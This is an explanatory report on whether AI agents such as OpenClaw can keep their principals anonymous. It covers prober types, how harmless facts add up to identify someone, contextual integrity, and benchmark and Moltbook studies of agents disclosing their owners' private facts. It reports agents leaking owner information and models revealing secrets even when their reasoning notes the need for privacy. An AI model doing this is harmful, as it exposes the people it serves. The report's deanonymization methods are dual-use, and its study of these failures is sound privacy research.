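# Can an AI agent keep its principal anonymous under adversarial probing?

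## The task and how failure is measured

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it act by itself over time, for example by posting on forums, browsing the web or sending email. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, though many writers say "owner" or "operator" instead. Some principals want an agent to take part in public discussion without revealing who they are. A nurse might want one to argue about hospital policy under an invented name, and a company might want one to answer questions in a forum where its own name would influence the replies. The simplest safeguard is an instruction-based protection, in which the agent is told in writing not to reveal its principal and nothing else prevents it from doing so.

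A prober is anyone trying to learn who the principal is by reading, questioning or investigating. Probers range from a bored forum member to a court, so the claim that an agent keeps its principal anonymous means little unless it specifies the prober and what counts as failure. A more basic question is how much the agent knows that could identify the principal.

### What the model can read about its principal

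The context is everything the model can read when it writes: instructions, memory, files, earlier messages and the results its tools return. Unless it guesses, a model can state only private facts about its principal that are in its context, and a personal agent's context contains a great many such facts.

OpenClaw is the best-documented case. It is free software for running a personal agent, first released under another name in November 2025 by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the owner's machine, passes text to a language model such as Claude or GPT, and takes orders through ordinary messaging apps. Each agent has a folder of plain text files. According to the documentation page *Agent runtime*, OpenClaw copies several of these files into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation) on the first turn of every new session. Separate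 files hold the agent's operating rules, its persona and tone, its name, a profile of the user (USER.md) and a long-term memory (MEMORY.md). The model therefore has its principal's profile in the prompt before anyone asks a question.

USER.md deserves the closest look because it describes the person the agent works for. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *USER template* had blanks for the person's name, pronouns and time zone, followed by a prompt to learn over time what they care about, what they are working on and what annoys them. OpenClaw's *User model* describes a newer scheme, in which the file contains up to 4,000 characters of directives covering preferences, communication style, relationships and active projects. The new format offers little protection, because a directive such as "Never book calls during the Tuesday dialysis session" still reveals medical information.

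The agent also adds to its own memory. It writes daily notes, and before compressing a long conversation, the program runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save important context to disk, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. A background process called "dreaming", on by default, then moves material that repeatedly proves useful from the notes into MEMORY.md. A principal who mentioned a sick parent in March may have forgotten doing so by November, when the fact is still in the prompt. The principal can open and edit all of these files, so they can be audited before the agent's first public post. The assessor should audit the running agent rather than rely on the manual, which is inconsistent about when daily notes load. According to the *Memory overview*, the notes for today and yesterday load when the user starts a fresh session, but according to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*,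 daily notes enter the context only when something recalls them.

Recall adds more to the context. The agent can search its notes by meaning, including memory files the owner has imported from other assistants such as Claude Code and, if the right setting is on, transcripts of old conversations. Some memory entries have trigger phrases. When an incoming message matches one closely enough, OpenClaw inserts the entry into the context as a hidden block, up to three per turn. If strangers can write to the agent, a question about a fact could therefore cause OpenClaw to add that fact to the context.

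The agent may also be able to read personal files elsewhere on the computer, such as a CV or a tax return. The workspace is only the folder where its file tools start, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that those tools can reach other places on the machine unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which confines them. Leaving a file out of the prompt does not prevent the agent from opening it. OpenClaw's developers describe their own system for choosing whose profile to load as "prompt selection, not filesystem secrecy".

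Connected accounts can cause disclosures that nobody asked for. If a user has signed in with a verified account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, OpenClaw by default credits that account as co-author of code changes from shared sessions. OpenClaw puts the exact credit line in the system prompt, with an instruction to add it. An agent ordered to keep its principal secret would then also be under instruction to put the principal's account name in a public record.

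Most of what researchers know about how such agents behave in public comes from Moltbook, a forum resembling Reddit that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought in March. Agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. OpenClaw wakes the agent with a prompt at set intervals, about every 30 minutes according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by the research group Bau Lab on its own agents. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt goes into the agent's active session, so an agent that drafted its owner's emails in the morning can post to the forum in the afternoon with that material still in its context. In that study, 34.6% of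 the agents disclosed sensitive personal information about their owners.

Moltbook is poorly suited to testing anonymity, though. Owners claim their agents by posting a message from their own Twitter accounts, and of the 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February, 17,745 had such an account publicly attached. Owners who are already publicly linked to an agent have little reason to tell it to hide their identity. Some posts that appear to be an agent talking about its owner may also have been written by the owner. According to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of 228,684 Moltbook posts, people can publish through agent accounts with a simple program, and two spam campaigns did so at a rate that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

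### Three ways to fail

*Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011) defines anonymity as not being identifiable within a set of subjects, called the anonymity set. For a principal, that set is everyone who still fits what the prober knows. Anonymity therefore depends on the set's size and make-up, and a principal can lose it gradually as the prober learns more, even if no single disclosure identifies them.

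Pseudonymity means acting under a lasting name other than one's own. An agent with a forum account is nearly always pseudonymous, because its handle links all its posts there. Unlinkability is a property of pairs, such as two messages. Much of this vocabulary comes from Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*. Lantern's online digest of the paper gives a formal definition, under which two messages with *n* possible senders are unlinkable when the probability that one person sent both stays close to 1/*n*. An agent that uses the same handle on two forums has given up unlinkability between them, even if nobody yet has any idea who its principal is.

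The narrower idea of relationship anonymity fits the agent's case best. It has an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Database Systems* and means that an observer can identify both parties to a communication but cannot tell that they communicate with each other. A town councillor may be a public figure, and the councillor's agent may run an account that half the town reads, but the connection between the councillor and the account has to stay hidden.

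An agent can lose that connection in three ways:

- **Disclosure.** The agent makes a statement that reveals a fact about its principal.
- **Linkage.** A prober establishes that two accounts belong to the same principal.
- **Naming.** A prober attaches a real name, of a person or an organisation, to the agent.

Disclosure, identification and linkage can each happen without the others. An agent that mentions its principal's diabetes has disclosed something, but this may not help anyone identify the principal. A payment record can reveal the principal's name even if the agent said nothing revealing. Linkage often harms the principal indirectly, when the second account turns out to be an old one that carries their real name.

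The measured failure rate depends on whether testers count posts or agents. If one of an agent's 200 posts mentions its principal's employer, the failure rate is 0.5% by posts, but the agent counts as having failed. The 34.6% on Moltbook is a share of agents. That is closer to what a principal cares about, because one post is enough to disclose the information, and other people may have copied it before anyone deletes it.

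For linkage and naming, researchers report precision and recall. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right, and recall is the share of all true matches that the prober finds. Suppose 100 agents have hidden principals, and a prober names principals for 50 of them and gets 45 right. Precision is 90% and recall is 45%. Recall is roughly the principal's risk of exposure, while precision shows how far to trust the prober's answers. Low precision also harms outsiders, since each wrong answer can blame someone for an agent they don't run.

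Precision depends heavily on how often the principal is among the candidates the prober considers. Suppose a method names the right person half the time when that person is among the candidates, and names a wrong person 2% of the time whether or not the right one is there. On 1,000 accounts whose principals are all among the candidates, it yields 500 right names and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 96%. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts have a principal among the candidates, it yields 5 right names and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 20%. High precision in an experiment where every target had a match is therefore weak evidence of how precise a prober would be when few targets have one.

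### Five kinds of prober

What a prober can do matters more than how clever the prober is. The following ladder sorts probers by their means.

| Prober | Means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive reader | Reads everything the account has published, with dates and times | A forum member who has followed the account for months |
| Questioner | Replies to the agent, sends it messages and steers the conversation | A journalist who poses as a fellow hobbyist |
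| Investigator with web search | Looks for a matching person anywhere on the open web | A blogger who wants to know who is behind a campaign |
| Holder of a candidate list | Compares the account with a limited set of known people | An employer who suspects one of 400 staff |
| Party with account records | Looks up who registered, paid or logged in | The platform, the vendor that hosts the model, or a court that orders either to answer |

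An adversary who only reads the agent's posts is easy to underrate. Reading leaves no trace in the agent's conversations and gives the agent no request to refuse, and over a year the reader can piece together information that no single post contains. An adversary who questions the agent can choose the subject, return under a new name after a refusal, and ask for ten small things instead of one large one.

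Few people used to investigate who was behind an anonymous profile, because it took hours of skilled work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave the job to language models with web search, for $1 to $4 per profile. A candidate list makes the search easier still, and an ex-partner, a rival firm or a personnel department often starts with a very short one. Lermen and colleagues point out that with only two candidates a coin toss is right half the time, whereas picking one person out of ten thousand takes a much stronger attack.

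The agent's discretion does little to protect its principal from a party with account records. The platform has the email address used to register the account, and the model vendor has a record of who pays. Such records are sometimes exposed. In February 2026, security researchers found Moltbook's database open to outsiders, with 35,000 email addresses in it.

The rungs are not strictly ordered. An employer with a staff list may never think to question the agent, and a court can obtain a name without reading a single post. A test result therefore applies only to the kind of prober used in the test. If an agent did not name its principal during an hour of questioning, that does not show the principal would stay anonymous if an investigator read the same transcript and then searched the web.

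### How harmless facts add up

Most of these probers, except the one with account records, rely on aggregation, combining facts that are harmless individually until few people fit them all. For example, an invented principal lives in a city of 3,000,000, and over some months her agent lets slip that she is a pharmacist, looks after a parent with dementia, and keeps bees. The shares below are also invented.

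| Fact | True of | People left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | – | 3,000,000 | – |
| Pharmacist | 1 in 500 | 6,000 | 9.0 |
| Parent with dementia | 1 in 20 | 300 | 4.3 |
| Keeps bees | 1 in 300 | 1 | 8.2 |

One bit of information halves the number of people who could be the principal. A fact true of one person in *k* carries log₂ *k* bits, and singling out one person among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, which is about 21.5 for 3,000,000 people. The three facts together carry 9.0 + 4.3 + 8.2 = 21.5 bits. Because bits add, a principal can keep a running total of what the agent has published and see how much of the 21.5 remains. A candidate list reduces the number of bits needed. An employer choosing among 400 staff needs only 8.6, and the fact about the bees provides 8.2 of them.

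The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that beekeeping is as common among pharmacists with an ailing parent as in the city at large. It is probably more common among them, because people with a parent of that age are mostly over forty, and most beekeepers probably are too. If it is three times as common, three people remain instead of one, and the beekeeping fact provides 6.6 bits. The error can also go the other way. If the family fact were a newborn baby instead, beekeepers might be rarer among the new parents than the multiplication assumes, and fewer people would remain than it predicts. Probers and principals rarely have figures for such combinations.

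Even if the facts are perfectly independent, "one left" is an average. The principal fits her own description, and on average about one *other* resident fits it by chance. The probability that nobody else fits is about 37% (*e*⁻¹), and a prober who found everyone matching and picked one at random would be right about 63% of the time. The last few bits of information do the most to identify her. One more fact true of 1 in 20 people, such as that she cycles to work, raises the probability that she is the only match to 95%.

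The count also treats everyone left in the crowd as equally likely to be the principal, which is seldom true. According to Lantern's digest of Pfitzmann and Hansen, a system can give its users strong anonymity as a group and still poorly protect a "likely suspect" with distinctive habits. Running an agent is itself a distinctive habit. If one resident in a hundred does it, the account's existence reveals another 6.6 bits before the agent has written anything, and only about three of the 300 pharmacists with an ailing parent remain likely candidates.

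In practice, a fact narrows the list of candidates only if the prober can find out whom it fits. Pharmacists often appear in public registers and beekeepers in their associations' newsletters, but nobody publishes a list of people whose parents have dementia. For a long time, the difficulty of finding such information protected people better than one would expect from the arithmetic.

Researchers studied how easily a few details identify people in real populations long before there were agents. In the best-known result, which Lermen and colleagues cite as seminal, Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of people in the United States. A rough calculation shows how so few details can identify so many people. Some 80 years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations. If the 8,000 residents of one postcode are distributed among them at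 random, about 87% will have a combination to themselves. In a postcode of 30,000 the share is nearer 60%, so the national figure depends a good deal on how many people live in large postcodes. In 2006 Philippe Golle repeated the analysis with data from the 2000 census, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, and found 63%. The lower figure is safer to quote.

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues did something similar with mobile phone location data, in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people. A person's points are far from independent, since most people keep returning to the same few places, but those places differ so much between people that a handful of points is enough. An agent that occasionally mentions where its principal is having lunch publishes similar, though less exact, data.

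Both results measure uniqueness, which is not enough to name someone. Being the only person in a data set with a given pattern does no harm until someone matches that pattern to a second source that includes names. In Sweeney's case that source was an electoral roll, and for the agent's lunches it could be the principal's own tagged photographs.

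## Deciding which facts about the principal may be shared

An agent told "Keep me anonymous" has to work out which statements would identify its principal. It needs rules about particular facts, such as whether it may mention the principal's city, profession or dog. A simple list of private facts isn't enough, because the same fact can be harmless in one context and reveal who the principal is in another. Researchers who test language models for privacy often use a theory based on this observation, called contextual integrity.

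### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addressed surveillance in public, where older theories of privacy gave little help because the people being watched had hidden nothing. She proposed contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the social context the information came from. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a given setting. In a medical setting, for example, it is appropriate to share one's physical condition but not one's salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next.

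Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, denies that privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it. People mostly care that information flows appropriately, she argues, and a great deal of it should flow. To compare a flow with the norms, one has to specify five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
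- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as with consent, in confidence, by sale or under a warrant

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that a description of an information flow is ambiguous unless it includes all five parameters. The description must also identify people by their roles, because we can infer someone's training and obligations from "doctor" but not from "person A".

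A flow of information that departs from an established norm is presumed to be a violation, but closer inspection can change that judgement. The evaluator weighs the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as freedom of speech, and then the purposes of the social context. For example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The established norm is favoured when the case is unclear, but a new flow can be justified, as when doctors report infections to health officials against a patient's wishes.

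### One city, two flows

Suppose an agent orders groceries and gives the delivery service its principal's address, including her city. That evening, it mentions in a forum discussion of bus fares that she lives in that city.

| Parameter | Delivery service | Public forum |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, as a customer's assistant | The agent, as a pseudonymous member |
| Recipient | A firm with an order to deliver | Anyone, now or later, including probers |
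| Subject | The principal, as a customer | The principal, as the hidden person behind the account |
| Type of information | Delivery address | Clue to who she is |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for this delivery | Published, with no limit on copying or reuse |

Giving a firm the principal's name for a delivery follows the ordinary norms of shopping, but it is harmless only if the agent doesn't order under its forum handle. If it did, the firm would have the handle and the principal's name in one record.

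The forum post is harder to judge. Forum members often mention their own cities without objection, but then the sender is also the subject and has chosen to speak. The agent is speaking about someone else, who has asked it to keep her anonymous. It is more like a secretary telling strangers where the boss lives, which a good secretary would not do without asking first. By that standard, the post breaches a transmission principle, the subject's consent, even though a city is not a sensitive fact.

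However, the standard for secretaries is borrowed, because forums have no settled norms for agents that talk about their principals. Nissenbaum accepts that some new practices have no established counterpart, and she judges those directly by the interests, values and purposes involved. A discussion of bus fares is better if readers know which city the writer means, and in a city of 3,000,000, many people could be the principal. The principal might reasonably agree to the post, so the sensible rule is that the agent may name her city with her permission, rather than never.

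If a fact about the principal, such as the principal's city, is already public, perhaps on a staff page, that is often a reason to withhold it, because a prober can look it up and see whom it fits. An agent that repeats a line from a staff page reveals nothing new about the person on the page, but it does reveal that the line is true of whoever is behind the account. Nissenbaum also rejects the "already public" defence in general. Ten people who each glimpse your shopping on ten occasions are different from one party that records all of it, and a court file in a courthouse is different from the same file online.

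### Fifty acceptable posts

Suppose the principal has approved every fact, and the agent spreads them over fifty posts. Each post is acceptable on its own, but the facts together fit only one person.

To illustrate this kind of inference, Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Another guest later greets the priest and says he was the priest's first penitent. The two remarks identify the guest as a murderer only when combined. In a better-known case, the retailer Target inferred from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that an inferred fact needs its own evaluation, whatever norms applied to the facts behind it, so permission to hold a shopping record does not include permission to know about a pregnancy.

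She adds that restricting a dangerous combination can justify restricting its harmless ingredients. Her analogy is fertiliser, which terrorists have used to make bombs. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed requiring anyone buying more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate to register.

The theory can explain what went wrong in the fifty posts if we treat "who the principal is" as its own type of information. Its reaching forum readers then breaches a norm, however they worked it out. But this gives the agent little help at post 31, when the next fact is as innocuous as the previous thirty, because none of the theory's five parameters covers what the recipient already knows. The fertiliser proposal works because it has a threshold, and an anonymity rule likewise needs a limit on the running total of what the agent has disclosed. Nissenbaum says she once believed that monitoring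 flows "case by case" could protect privacy well enough, but that the scale of modern data now overwhelms this approach. She instead offers principles, such as putting the burden of proof on whoever processes the data, and says she has no clear set of recommendations.

*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) combines the theory with differential privacy, which does keep a total. Differential privacy adds statistical noise to results computed from a database, and a parameter, ε, limits how much each result can reveal about any one person. The values of ε for successive results add up to an overall budget, and the paper proposes choosing ε according to the social context. This guarantee doesn't apply to an agent's posts, because they are prose. Counting bits, as in the example of the beekeeping pharmacist, is much cruder but can be applied to prose.

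Style and timing are a worse problem for contextual integrity (CI). Nissenbaum uses the term "data primitives" for traces that mean nothing until someone interprets them, such as a mouse click or a pair of GPS coordinates. In her example, one person sees a dent in wet sand as a footprint, while a tracker might recognise it as the print of an escaped prisoner. Punctuation habits and a posting record that goes quiet at 8:40 every weekday are similar traces. Nobody would describe the commas in the agent's remark about bus fares as personal information, so no norm applies to them. Nissenbaum concedes that such data "escape CI's privacy norms entirely". This is a less serious flaw than it sounds, because Nissenbaum (2007) presented the theory as a way of evaluating flows and not as a full definition of privacy. But it means that even the best list of shareable facts can't protect a principal whose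 style or timetable identifies her.

### How well models apply such norms

A rule also works only if the model applies it correctly. The tests below involve no attacker, so they don't cover probers who invent a social context to get a fact.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test with four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, models rated how sensitive a type of information was, and GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86. At the third level, one character had confided a secret to another, who now had a reason to share it, and the correlation fell to 0.10. At the hardest level, the model summarised a meeting for everyone who attended, including a colleague who joined after the others had discussed a secret about her. Although the prompt told the model to preserve privacy, GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of summaries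 and ChatGPT in 57%.

Those models are long obsolete, but one result still matters for assessing agents. When ChatGPT was asked directly whether sharing a secret was acceptable, it answered wrongly in only 4% of the third-level scenarios. When it wrote the character's reply itself, it revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts in 93% of them. In about half of the failures the researchers inspected, the model's reasoning included the need for privacy, but it revealed the secret anyway. An agent's correct account of its own disclosure policy is therefore poor evidence that it will follow the policy, so the assessor has to read what it writes.

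*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the situation of an agent with a long memory. It used ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal facts each, covering areas such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. The model being tested received all of a person's facts as memories and wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. GPT-5 had labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, posing in turn as people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. *CIMemories* scored only the pairs of facts and tasks on which all three personas agreed.

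The model attempted every task five times. The violation score is the share of facts that it revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that reached the recipient.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
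| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These rates are cumulative, not per message. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts per task, the figure after 40 tasks rose to 25.1%. Much of the leakage comes from repetition. If an agent has a 1% chance of revealing a given fact in each post, and the posts are independent, it has about a 40% chance of revealing it at least once in fifty posts.

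Models were fairly good at choosing the right subject but poor at choosing which details within it to share. Writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 gave 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14.3% of those it should have kept back. Other mistakes were cruder, such as telling emergency room staff about a withheld $3,500 bonus. Violations also rose as the researchers added more inappropriate facts to the memory, which is a good reason to delete any facts a forum agent doesn't need. Switching on reasoning reduced violations in one Qwen model with almost no loss of completeness, but in ConfAIde, telling GPT-4 and ChatGPT to work step by step had not helped.

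The researchers also gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, which reduced both violations and completeness. Lower completeness is a real loss in a loan application. A hidden principal can tolerate it more easily, because a forum argument rarely depends on facts about her and an agent that says too little does her no harm.

The scores probably understate the danger to anonymity, because the judging model counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it explicitly and in full. "A hospital in the north" would not have counted, though it rules out most hospitals. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) objects that many of the data set's memories make sense only alongside others, and that much of the released data has empty labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

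Training can reduce inappropriate disclosure. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model inappropriately revealed about 26% of the facts by the end of 48 tasks, while a specially trained version stayed below 5%. But according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can unintentionally lead it to volunteer private details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A principal should therefore repeat any test after changing the model.

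CIMemories scores each fact separately, so it doesn't test combinations of facts. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests them with 288 invented cases in which no single session contains the secret but the whole history does. In one case, an early session establishes that a code name stands for a rent arrears repayment schedule at a neighbourhood centre. Later sessions connect the user to that code name and supply a date. The agent then has to write to a letting desk about changing a payment date, a task that doesn't require mentioning the arrears.

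The researchers told Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret. The model disclosed the secret in 22.9% of cases with the full history in its context, and in 5.9% to 13.9% with six memory systems that stored and retrieved notes. A larger model may disclose less, though it may also be better at putting clues together. In some cases, the researchers removed only the clues connecting one session to another. That could change whether the model stated the secret even though every sensitive value they checked for was still visible, so searching an agent's memory for sensitive words would miss the effect of these clues.

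An agent can leak its principal's preferences just as it can leak facts. *BenchPreS* tests whether models apply a user's remembered preferences when writing to third parties who should not see them. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also over-applied them more. An agent that has learned its principal's favourite sign-off may well use it on the forum.

### A rule for one principal

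A hypothetical nurse wants her agent to argue about staffing levels under a pseudonym. She most fears probing by her own hospital, which employs 600 nurses and may suspect that the writer is one of them. The proportions in her rule are also hypothetical.

| Class | Facts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Free | She is a nurse; her country; published figures on staffing | The agent may share these at any time |
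| Conditional | She works nights (1 in 4); has over ten years' experience (1 in 2); has a child under five (1 in 6) | Only when the argument needs the fact, and only within the limit |
| Never | Her name, hospital, city and ward; colleagues and patients; dated events at work; hobbies with public member lists; arguments she has made at staff meetings | No exceptions, and the agent neither confirms nor denies any guess, right or wrong |
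| Limit | Everything the account has ever published, taken together | At least 50 of the 600 nurses must still fit |

The free facts are true of every nurse on the hospital's list, so sharing them doesn't help the hospital identify her. The conditional facts are allowed to reduce the number of nurses she could be by a factor of 12 at most, or about 3.6 bits. Sharing that she works nights and has long experience leaves 75 nurses, which is acceptable, but adding that she has a young child would leave about 12. She works in intensive care, as do 1 in 15 of the nurses. Sharing that fact alone would leave 40 people, so she has classified it as "never". Any fact not in the table also counts as "never" until she classifies it.

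The shares have to describe this hospital, since national figures could be badly wrong for it. The estimate of 75 is also right only if the two facts are independent. If experienced nurses mostly avoid nights, fewer than 75 will fit both. A minimum of 50 leaves some room for such errors, but none if the hospital can find out which nurses run agents, because if one in a hundred does, that is only six people.

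The limit covers posts that are no longer in the agent's context, so the agent needs a written record of every conditional fact it has published, including those in deleted posts. The nurse should check the record against the account's posts, because the agent may not record a fact it revealed by accident. A filter outside the model could enforce the "never" list, but only the record shows how much of the limit is left.

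## What agents disclose without being asked

Before questioning an agent, an assessor needs to know how much it reveals about its principal in ordinary posts without being asked. The best evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who found that 34.6% of Moltbook agents disclosed sensitive facts about their owners. None of those agents is known to have been told to hide anyone's identity, so the figure describes what agents do by default.

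### Owner facts in 44,588 posts

Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents to their owners' Twitter accounts and collected the 44,588 posts those agents had written by 2 February 2026, the end of Moltbook's first week. Half of the agents had posted no more than twice. The researchers gave each post, with no other context, to Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and asked whether the post disclosed personal or sensitive information about the human owner. They told the model to ignore what the agent wrote about itself and to lean towards "no" when uncertain. They then removed any category of fact that already appeared in the agent's public profile.

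The judge flagged 9,601 posts, 6,220 of them with high confidence. The published results count only those 6,220, which are 14.0% of all posts and come from 34.6% of agents. One post can contain several kinds of fact, so the shares below add up to more than the total.

| Kind of fact | Share of disclosing posts | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 75.5% | 27.3% |
| Location | 27.2% | 12.1% |
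| Family and relationships | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Money | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| Daily routine | 10.4% | 4.6% |
| Health | 2.4% | 1.0% |

Agents most often disclose their principal's occupation and location, which a prober can often look up. How much these facts narrow the anonymity set varies widely. "My human is a developer" rules out few people on a forum whose early users were largely developers, while a job title with a named employer may leave a dozen people.

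The researchers ranked the categories by sensitivity, which is a poor guide to how easily a fact identifies someone. They put daily routine in the least sensitive of three tiers. Yet one of their examples in that category, a post about a morning report the agent prepares, gives the owner's time zone, mentions his children and names an app he makes. App stores usually list the developer, so that post might be enough to identify him.

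To check the judge, two of the researchers read 600 of the flagged posts and 361 of the posts it had passed. They rejected 12.0% of the high-confidence flags and 41.1% of the medium-confidence ones, and found that six of the passed posts (1.7%) did disclose something. Applying those rates to all the posts gives about 8,000 disclosures, or 18% of posts instead of the published 14%. The high-confidence flags would then have caught only about two thirds of the disclosures. The estimate is rough because it relies on those six posts, but it suggests that 14% is too low.

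### Some agents leak much more than others

A rate of 14% per post is a poor guide to any particular agent's behavior. If every post independently had a 14% chance of disclosing something, the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* posts would be 1 − 0.86ⁿ, which is 53% for five posts and higher for longer records. Luo and colleagues found that only 47.9% of the 2,259 agents with five or more posts had disclosed something. This suggests that some agents leak repeatedly while others post many times without a leak.

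Agents with only one or two posts, by contrast, disclosed more often than a flat rate would predict. The published subtotals imply that 29% of them disclosed something, whereas a flat rate of 14% per post would give at most 26%, even if they had all posted twice. The clustering may partly reflect what the agents were posting about, since first posts are often introductions, where it is natural to mention the owner, and some of the busiest accounts were spam bots with nothing personal to reveal.

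*Agents in the Wild* (2026) used a pattern scan to look for technical leaks on Moltbook and counted 25,376 potential security issues, such as exposed keys and internal addresses. A single agent accounted for 8,118 of them. That agent may have been an automated scanning tool, so its count is weak evidence about personal assistants.

Clustering changes what a principal should conclude from an average. Suppose half of all agents never leak and the other half leak in 28% of their posts. The average is still 14%, but after 50 posts only half of the agents have leaked. If every agent leaked at the same 14% rate, almost all of them would have. In this simple case, ten clean posts would reduce the chance that a given agent is a leaky one from 50% to about 4%. Real agents won't divide so neatly, and one with a low but steady leak rate would easily pass a ten-post test. Even so, a principal would learn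 far more from testing their own agent than from a published average.

### Why agents resemble their owners

Luo and colleagues connect these disclosures to what they call behavioural transfer, the tendency of an agent to resemble its particular owner. They measured 43 features of topic, values, emotional tone and style in up to ten recent tweets from each owner and in the agent's posts. For each feature they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if owners and their agents fall in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

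The correlations between owners and their agents were statistically significant for 37 of the 43 features, but nearly all were small, with a median of 0.067 across all 43. Capitalisation had the highest, at 0.174, followed by talk of cryptocurrency at 0.166. The use of "they" words had a correlation of 0.142 and average post length 0.139, while hashtags had none. No single feature comes close to identifying an owner. Even for capitalisation, an owner who uses more capitals than the typical owner has an agent that uses more than the typical agent about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

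The researchers cite an earlier estimate that the consistency of one person's style across platforms is only 0.10 to 0.15, so the agents' correlations are less negligible than they look. They also reassigned agents to owners at random 10,000 times, and all 37 correlations exceeded what random pairing produced. Agents therefore resemble their particular owners, not just the sort of person who joined Moltbook. Some of this resemblance may come from sharing a language, though. An owner who tweets in Chinese probably has an agent that posts in Chinese, which would by itself align features based on capital letters and English word lists.

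*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) came to the opposite conclusion, that agents rarely inherit their creator's identity. It found an overlap of 1.9% between owners' Twitter profiles and agents' Moltbook profiles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two short profiles written by the same person might also share few words, and 71.1% of the owners' accounts had a default picture and no profile text. The paper also didn't include randomly matched pairs, the comparison that makes the other result persuasive.

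Luo and colleagues consider four channels through which an owner's habits could reach an agent:

- the agent's public profile, which reflects how the owner set it up
- private configuration files on the owner's machine
- Moltbook itself, if it copied owners' tweets into agents' prompts
- accumulated interaction, meaning what an agent picks up while working for its owner

The public profile can't be the main channel, because 33 of the 37 correlations remained significant among the roughly 5,300 agents with no profile text. Moltbook is unlikely to have copied the information from owners' tweets, because its privacy policy lists the username, display name, picture and email address as data it gets from an owner's Twitter login, and doesn't mention permission to read tweets.

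Private files are harder to rule out because outsiders cannot see them. The researchers reason that an owner who had configured only the agent's tone would get an agent that matched them in tone but little else. Agent-owner pairs that were alike in one respect tended slightly to be alike in others, with an average correlation of 0.092. The researchers therefore favour accumulated interaction as the explanation most consistent with the evidence, but they do not claim to have proven it. However, a single configuration file covering topics, tone and style would produce the same pattern.

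Under either of those explanations, deleting the public profile would do little to protect the principal. It would help more to remove facts about the principal from the agent's files and keep the agent's private work out of the session that posts.

Agents that resembled their owners more closely also disclosed slightly more. Agents with transfer one standard deviation higher were 1.32 percentage points more likely to make at least one disclosure. The association stayed positive in all 1,000 simulations in which the researchers altered the labels to mimic the judge's errors. But it is too small to serve as a warning sign, and it may be partly circular, because both measurements come from the same posts. For example, a post about the owner's job in crypto trading counts as a disclosure and also makes the agent's topics more like the owner's.

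### Addresses, account names and software

Searches for text with a fixed format find much less than a model judge does. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran one on 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. It found 1,237 distinct email addresses across 7,944 matches. The researchers could not determine how many were valid, and some could belong to companies or be made-up examples. The search also found 806 distinct IP addresses, 321 of which responded when the researchers checked them.

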